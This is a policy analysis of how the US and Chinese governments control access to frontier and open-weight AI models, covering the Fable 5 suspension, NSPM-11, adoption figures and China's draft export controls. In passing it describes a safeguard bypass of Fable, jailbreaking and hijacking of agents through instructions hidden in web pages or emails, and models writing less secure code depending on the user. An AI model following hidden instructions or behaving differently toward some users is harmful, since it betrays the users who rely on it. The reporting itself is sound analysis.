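The US government has found it easier to stop a company from offering a model than to make it cooperate. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order against foreign use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Fable had been on public sale for about three days.

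The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government gave it no written evidence to respond to.

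On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

This supports part of the concentration argument. The US government made two of the world's most capable models unavailable within hours, which it could not have done if Anthropic had published their weights. A similar order against Kimi K3 could have punished American companies for using the model, but it would not have removed any copies abroad.

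The order also took the models away from American defenders and showed allies how suddenly they could lose access. If it had lasted, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not have used its best models, which would have slowed the lab the policy was supposed to protect.

### Government vetting and Memorandum 11

Anthropic says the US government, the UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours before launch trying to get around Fable's safeguards, and that none found a method that worked across a wide range of requests. The US government still used export controls to withdraw the model days after its release.

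Anthropic says it supports letting the government block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Without such a law, a lab can pass every test it agreed to and still not know whether it may sell the model, and an official who sees a real danger has to find another law that happens to apply.

Trump had signed a memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI a week before the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), often called Memorandum 11, tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or significantly change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. They must also speed up purchases of advanced models from several suppliers.

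Those rules concern AI systems that the government uses. They don't give the government a right to a lab's unreleased models or require the lab to reveal what models it has. A company could sell the Pentagon last year's model and keep a far better one for itself without breaking any of the rules.

Memorandum 11 may do more to keep models out of foreign hands. It directs the Secretary of War, the National Security Agency and others to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The government could share intelligence about threats, help vet employees and make data centres more secure. Labs probably need this kind of help to reach level 5.

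Accepting the government's help with security would also give it more influence over the lab. Officials who help protect a model will probably learn what it can do, and vetting can affect who is allowed to work on it. A lab that wants to keep a decisive capability from China may therefore have to share control of it with the US government. That would be awkward for Anthropic, because the Department of War would be protecting the company while excluding its products.

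The memorandum also forbids agencies to use AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. EPIC, a privacy organisation, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The wording still allows the problem Amodei described, since the government can legally buy many records.

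### Models that never leave the lab

The public learns little from pre-release testing about a model that a lab uses only internally. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research models to themselves. If that happens, a decisive capability could exist for months while outsiders are still comparing public models.

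The weaknesses that unreleased models found in internet encryption are the clearest example so far. According to Daily Sabah, the National Security Agency said on 2 December that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, but officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread.

In this case the government learned of the discovery because the companies reported it. If one of the companies had kept quiet, that company would have known something about other countries' secret communications that intelligence services would pay a great deal for. Such a discovery is also easy to steal, because a mathematical weakness may fit on a few pages, whereas stealing a model means copying terabytes.

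Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wants independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reported. These evaluators could tell governments about capabilities that a company had missed or chosen not to disclose. But each evaluator would also know the lab's secrets, and RAND advises letting as few people as possible know them. A small, vetted group that reported only on capabilities, not methods, might be an acceptable compromise.

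### Open weights as a check on power

People who worry about a monopoly on powerful AI disagree about whom to fear. The Department of War worried that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Critics of the department worry more that the government will get everything it asks for and use it against its own citizens. A company could also abuse a monopoly, for instance by using a secret hacking model to spy on its competitors or regulators.

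Supporters of open weights see them as protection against all of these. The companies that signed Microsoft's open letter in July warned against relying on a few closed models. If Anthropic refuses a customer, or the government withdraws Fable again, the customer can switch to an open-weight model that nobody can turn off. Switching works well when a model a few months old is good enough, as it is for most businesses and for much of network defense.

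Open-weight models are a poor check on whoever holds a decisive capability. The holder's model would be several months ahead of any open-weight model, and the holder could run far more copies than a newspaper or an opposition party could afford. An open-weight equivalent might arrive only after the holder had used its advantage, or never, if the holder had used the time to slow everyone else down.

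Open weights can remove a check on the state. When Anthropic refuses to support mass surveillance, the government can download another model, train away its refusals and use it to sort location records. Sorting these records probably doesn't require the best model. Anthropic's refusal may therefore deny the government the best tool, but only laws and courts can forbid the surveillance.

Competition between closed labs limits what a company can demand, because its customers can go elsewhere. It let the Pentagon replace Anthropic with OpenAI within hours. But it also means that one company's refusal does little to restrain the government. A refusal would matter most if a single lab held a decisive capability, but the government would then have its strongest reason to carry out its February threat to use the Defense Production Act.

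## Who depends on whose open-weight models, and how Washington and Beijing respond

A country can gain influence from open-weight models without coming near a decisive capability. Most companies and ministries want a model that is good enough, cheap and under their own control, and since 2025 the strongest models of that kind have mostly come from China. The stakes are mainly who depends on whose models and who leads commercially, and both can change while the military balance stays the same.

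### How a published model spreads

Price often attracts developers to Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy access as a service, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Developers who download a Chinese model can train it further on their company's own data and write software around it. Other programmers make tools for popular models, and cloud companies tune their machines to run them, which gives the next developer another reason to choose the same model.

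The publisher gets some of this work for free. Sharma, the Fordham law professor, told GZERO Media that it benefits from "an ecosystem it did not have to build entirely by itself". A widely used model can also set technical standards. If most programmers write their tools for the way Qwen calls other software, competitors may have to copy that format to sell anything. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Rogin and Frankel, the White House wrote that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research.

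People who use a model with an American, Japanese or Singaporean name may not know that a Chinese lab did the original training. Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in August 2026, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's Sea-Lion, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, includes a version built on Alibaba's Qwen.

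American labs lose revenue when American companies use Chinese open-weight models instead of theirs, but Chinese labs don't necessarily gain it. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told Congress that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese model developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Two Republican-led committees, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), concluded after a seven-month investigation that Beijing is deliberately trying to make other countries depend on Chinese AI. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is good evidence of what Beijing wants, but it doesn't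 show that Beijing caused the releases, because Chinese labs also had commercial reasons to publish their models.

### What the adoption figures measure

The most quoted figures come from the American routing service OpenRouter. Chinese models processed close to 60 per cent of its tokens in July, nearly three times their share in January, according to Rogin and Frankel. By early December their share had reached 73 per cent. Uren reports that in August, 60 per cent of the tokens in requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

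Data from Vercel, another company that routes requests, show a similar pattern, though such numbers are unsteady. Open-weight models accounted for a record 62 per cent of its tokens on 22 August and 54 per cent three days later, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*.

Routing services attract developers who compare prices and switch easily. A bank that contracts directly with OpenAI has little reason to use one, so its requests don't appear in the figures. Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. If American tokens on OpenRouter cost ten times as much as Chinese ones on average, American labs, with 19 per cent of the tokens, would earn about 72 per cent of what customers spent on the two countries' models.

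The same figures leave out companies that run a model themselves. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. The committees therefore warned that spending on routing services could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are.

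Download figures, such as Chinese models' 41 per cent share on Hugging Face, count a student who tries a model once the same as a company that builds a product on it. Together, all these numbers show that Chinese models are now an ordinary choice for cheap, high-volume work, but not how many users would struggle without them.

### How much leverage the publisher has

Beijing cannot switch off the copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. But a Chinese lab, or the Chinese government through it, could withhold the next version or release it on worse terms. Moonshot has begun to impose worse terms by requiring some large sellers to sign an agreement. The harm from such restrictions would depend on how good the best alternative is.

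In December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese lab suddenly stopped publishing its models, users could switch to Ergo, but they would lose about three months of progress and have to cover the cost of moving. They could keep running the old Chinese model during the move, so they would have worse software for a while but no interruption.

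The difficulty of switching away from Chinese models varies a lot. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. Cursor, which built its main product on a Chinese model, told the committees it planned to "explore phasing out" such models because of geopolitical risk. The House Select Committee on China announced the findings in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). These answers show a supplier problem, but "addicted" is too strong a word for a company that expects to replace its hardest case in six months.

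The two House committees compare Chinese models with the telecoms equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American carriers. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that models are worse in one respect, because nobody can find every copy once people have renamed a model, adapted it and built it into other products. They seem right that models are harder to trace, but replacing a known copy should still be easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers.

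Beijing's leverage would grow if American companies stopped publishing competitive open-weight models, because users would have no comparable models to switch to. The committees found that the United States already lacks an alternative "at the price and performance the market demands". A government that had trained its civil servants to use Qwen and could not afford American prices would feel pressure from Beijing sooner than Airbnb would.

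Much of the traffic on OpenRouter also depends on the United States. A programmer in Brazil who uses a DeepSeek model through an American company relies on that company every day and on DeepSeek only for new models. Washington could interrupt the service much faster than the model would become obsolete if Beijing stopped DeepSeek from publishing new ones.

### Political bias and security flaws

A foreign model can also influence its users through what it writes. Chinese developers must follow Beijing's content rules, and the effects of training stay in the weights wherever someone runs them. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested.

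This bias matters little when a model arranges a refund for an Airbnb guest, but more when a school uses it to explain the history of Taiwan. Companies that build on a Chinese model can train much of the bias away if they notice it, but they may not think to test a translation model with questions about Tibet.

Security flaws affect ordinary businesses more directly. According to the Manhattan Institute, independent tests found Chinese models far easier than American ones to jailbreak, or talk out of their safeguards, and easier to hijack. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email, which the agent then follows instead of its user's. The institute adds that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. It wants American labs to publish more open weights, so these findings suit its argument, but CAISI also found DeepSeek's models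 much easier to hijack in 2025. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that newer models may do better.

The committees also warned that Chinese models could behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren calls this part of their case "handwavy" because the same could be true of any AI system. A hidden flaw is possible, but the warning is not evidence of one. DoorDash's approach seems sensible. It treats everything the model produces as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model's files, and uses overlapping safeguards.

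The committees accept that running a model domestically greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but this does not address bias or bad code.

### Open weights as insurance

For countries without a frontier lab, the more immediate worry may be losing access to American models. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including those in allied countries. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open weights break the dependence that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight". A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it during a dispute with Washington.

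A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also keep its records from a foreign company. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* cites the order to show that a company with a closed model holds its customers' history, and that an American court can decide who sees it. A foreign government that discusses its trade strategy with ChatGPT therefore risks having a court order those conversations disclosed.

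A country that keeps an open-weight model as insurance has to set it up before it is needed. This is easy with a small model, since Microsoft and Nvidia introduced hardware in May for laptops that can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. It is harder with a model as large as Kimi K3, because a health service with thousands of simultaneous users would have to run many copies on data-centre chips. Most of those chips come from Nvidia, an American company whose exports Washington controls. A country that already owns them can keep using them, but may not be able to buy replacements. If it buys Huawei's chips instead, it depends on China for both the model and the hardware.

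Foreign users who rent chips from an American cloud company would still depend on Washington, whatever model they run. Washington could cut them off just as it cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

A stored model also loses value as others improve. If it starts three months behind the closed frontier and task lengths keep doubling every four months, then a year later the best models will handle tasks about 13 times as long as it can. It would translate and search documents as well as before, but defending a network against an attacker with a newer model would become steadily harder.

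A supplier can also stop releasing open-weight models. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the proposals make India's access to future models from DeepSeek and Alibaba uncertain, but would not force Indian businesses to give up models they have already downloaded. Having several suppliers would reduce this risk. In March, Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition to develop open-weight frontier models. Its members include France's Mistral and India's Sarvam. Nvidia would gain from the extra demand for chips, but this would not disadvantage a country that wants a model from outside China.

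Open weights therefore insure a country well against a short interruption and poorly against a long one.

### The argument over a ban in Washington

In July, after the release of Kimi K3, the White House was reportedly considering adding Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence before supplying them with controlled technology. GZERO Media expected a listing to also cut off American access to the labs' models, but Z.ai's case suggests this would not happen automatically. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, yet *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company offers its products through Amazon's cloud service.

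More than 20 companies responded with the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", and nearly 150 eventually supported it. They claimed that broad access helps defenders and asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition or push innovation abroad. They also described distillation as a normal technique. OpenAI signed, although it had accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models in breach of its terms.

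The signatories' interests explain some of this. Meta, for instance, can give models away because it makes its money from advertising. But the letter's argument about competition doesn't depend on their motives. American firms would have higher costs if they had to give up the cheapest models while foreign competitors kept them.

A general ban would mainly have affected commercial leadership, by protecting the closed labs' revenue, and American companies' dependence on Chinese models. It would have barely changed the military balance, since Chinese forces would keep their models. It also would not have stopped criminals, who would be unlikely to obey it. In late September and early October, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks, according to public reports cited by the House committees.

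The debate has since moved from a general ban to narrower restrictions and ways of competing.

### Narrower restrictions and an American alternative

An order made public in October barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees proposed banning all Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. Their 12 recommendations, described in Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, would also remove the models from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

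These measures would reduce dependence where it could do the most damage, such as in a power company's control room. They might also protect against some attacks, if Chinese models are easier to hijack. Airbnb could still use Qwen for customer support. The hard part would be finding the models, because a contractor might buy software from a supplier that fine-tuned a Chinese model and renamed it without telling anyone.

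The committees also want a national initiative for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities, and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Uren considers a domestic alternative one of their best ideas, because companies will otherwise keep choosing Chinese models for their price. The initiative would affect dependence and commercial leadership, but it could also affect the military balance, which its supporters may not intend. "Lawful access" for training sounds much like permitted distillation. If American labs let others distil their best models into an open-weight model stronger than anything in China, Beijing could download it the same day.

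This risk is small as long as the published model is no better than the best Chinese one, and a model at that level is enough to give companies a choice. The Manhattan Institute thinks a model can be both strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe to publish, but only within a narrow range of capability.

Congress has been considering a milder measure, the House-sponsored Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in early September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It would promote American open models at home and abroad and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times calls this a double standard. The announcements would leave companies free to choose Chinese models and wouldn't change the price, which is a major reason they choose them. The Act would therefore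 probably reduce dependence less than a good American model would.

CAISI already tests Chinese open-weight models for the US government, including DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi K3. The results help most against crime, because defenders can learn from them what attackers can now do. But CAISI has no power over what Chinese labs release, and it would have less to test if Beijing restricted publication.

### Xi's two messages

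In his 17 July speech praising open source, Xi Jinping offered to help developing countries build up their AI. He also welcomed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had founded the day before with headquarters in Shanghai. Washington had just withdrawn two American models, which gave other countries a reason to take his offer seriously.

In the same speech, Xi warned that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep it secure. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that China's Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. According to The Wire China, the options included barring their public release.

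Xi's two aims are compatible as long as Chinese models are useful but not dangerous. They conflict when a model is good enough to attack Chinese networks, since anyone can download it and use it against China.

### The draft controls of 16 October

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of those 23, six would be banned and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

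The part that matters most for open weights is the licence for the core technology of leading models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model falls under it if it passes any one of three thresholds:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, safety, training efficiency or amount of use.

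The first threshold does not affect any released Chinese model yet. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. The same threshold appeared in a 2023 executive order by President Biden and in an American export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that May.

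The second threshold covers more models. Four Chinese models had crossed it by October, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Size is a suitable measure for Chinese labs because they have few chips and often build very large models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. But a lab could stay under the threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which the company says matches much larger models, is well below it.

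The top-ten test could still apply to such a model. It is also the vaguest of the three tests, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking and rankings often differ. A cheap model of moderate ability might need a licence simply because many people use it.

The draft would separately restrict exports of models trained on sensitive Chinese data. It would ban exports of models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data", with exceptions. A developer could therefore need a licence to export even a small, mediocre model if it was trained on important data.

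### What the exemptions leave open

How a company gives foreigners access matters as much as how strong the model is. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and the ministry's own answers, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduced in Chinese, give the following picture for a model above one of the thresholds:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
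|---|---|
| It published the weights before the rules took effect | No control |
| It publishes the weights of a new model | Licence, which should be automatic |
| It runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| It installs the model on someone else's servers abroad | Licence |
| It sells access through an app, website or programming interface | No control |

The ministry said that automatic licensing would let exports proceed as soon as a company reported them. If that happens, open-weight releases will continue much as before. But a government that issues automatic licences can later stop issuing them, which is easier than creating a new system in a crisis. Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. Colville expected the paperwork to delay or prevent some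 partnerships with global cloud companies.

The exemption for models that are already public gives labs a reason to publish before the final rules arrive. It also preserves foreign users' most basic safeguard, the ability to keep models they have downloaded, so only their access to future models is uncertain.

Foreigners could still pay for access to a controlled model on a Chinese company's servers. This would keep the revenue in China and let the company close a customer's account. It would also expose Chinese labs to distillation by foreign competitors, a problem American labs complain about now.

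The bans are stricter than the restrictions. One ban covers AI that generates and disguises malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A lab apparently couldn't publish a new model that met this definition, because automatic licences apply only to restricted technology. A restricted category covers AI that helps to find software flaws, which defenders also need to do.

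The draft's ban on attack tools would make crime harder and stop small states from downloading them. Its licences for weights would let Beijing put pressure on countries that depend on Chinese models, and would protect the labs' commercial secrets. The licences would affect the military balance only if a Chinese lab built something the Americans didn't have.

### The registration rule, and what followed

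The announcement immediately required companies to register exports of any listed technology before they happen, including exports begun but not finished by 16 October. The ministry learns from registration what is leaving the country, but registration is not a licence. The requirement lasts until the revised list takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision with such an interim rule.

The duty covers sales of technology to foreigners, licences for them to use it, and foreign takeovers of its owner. The takeover rule follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and a Chinese security review later reversed the deal. It is less clear whether publishing weights counts, since developers don't sign a contract with everyone who downloads them. But the registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which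 may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The state had an obvious interest in showing that the process was painless. Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November is more convincing evidence, because that model is above the two-trillion threshold and led the open-weight rankings, making it the kind of model the draft covers.

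But the labs have changed what they publish. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training, and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 before releasing it in November. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen private. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the draft. The connection is plausible for Moonshot and Tencent, whose changes targeted the ability that Beijing proposed to ban. It is weaker for Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed anyway.

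Removing hacking data makes a model less useful to criminals, but a determined user could add some of it back by fine-tuning the model. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

The public consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. Companies therefore have to register exports under a list without knowing its final scope.

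### Models as assets to be kept

China's draft proposal would require permission to send the weights of world-leading models abroad, but foreigners could still buy access to the models. This would lead to an arrangement that already exists in the United States, where labs keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to most of them. In June, the US government showed that it could decide who abroad had that access.

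Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hackers in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees hacking capabilities as "strategic assets". It is treating other technologies similarly. On 30 November the Commerce Ministry announced export licensing for some advanced humanoid robots. Chinese companies accounted for 97 per cent of humanoid robot shipments this year up to September. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) that China was systematically controlling technologies in which its firms play a key role.

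Washington and Beijing both want other countries to build on their models, so neither wants to restrict all of them to domestic use. Members of Congress want more American open-weight models because they fear losing the market to China. Beijing promises automatic licences because foreign users are a large part of what its labs have gained by publishing their models.

A lab that is behind can most easily win users worldwide without giving away much of military value. If a Chinese lab overtook the Americans, Beijing would have a much stronger reason to refuse a licence, and Washington would have less to lose from letting its own labs publish.

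The next large Chinese releases will test how automatic the licences are. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 are due in 2027, and Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A lack of chips could delay any of them, so a late release won't prove that Beijing held it back. If a lab finishes a model and sells access to it abroad but doesn't publish the weights, either the lab has decided it can earn more by keeping them or the government has told it to keep them. Foreign users would have trouble telling which, and either way they could download only the lab's older models.
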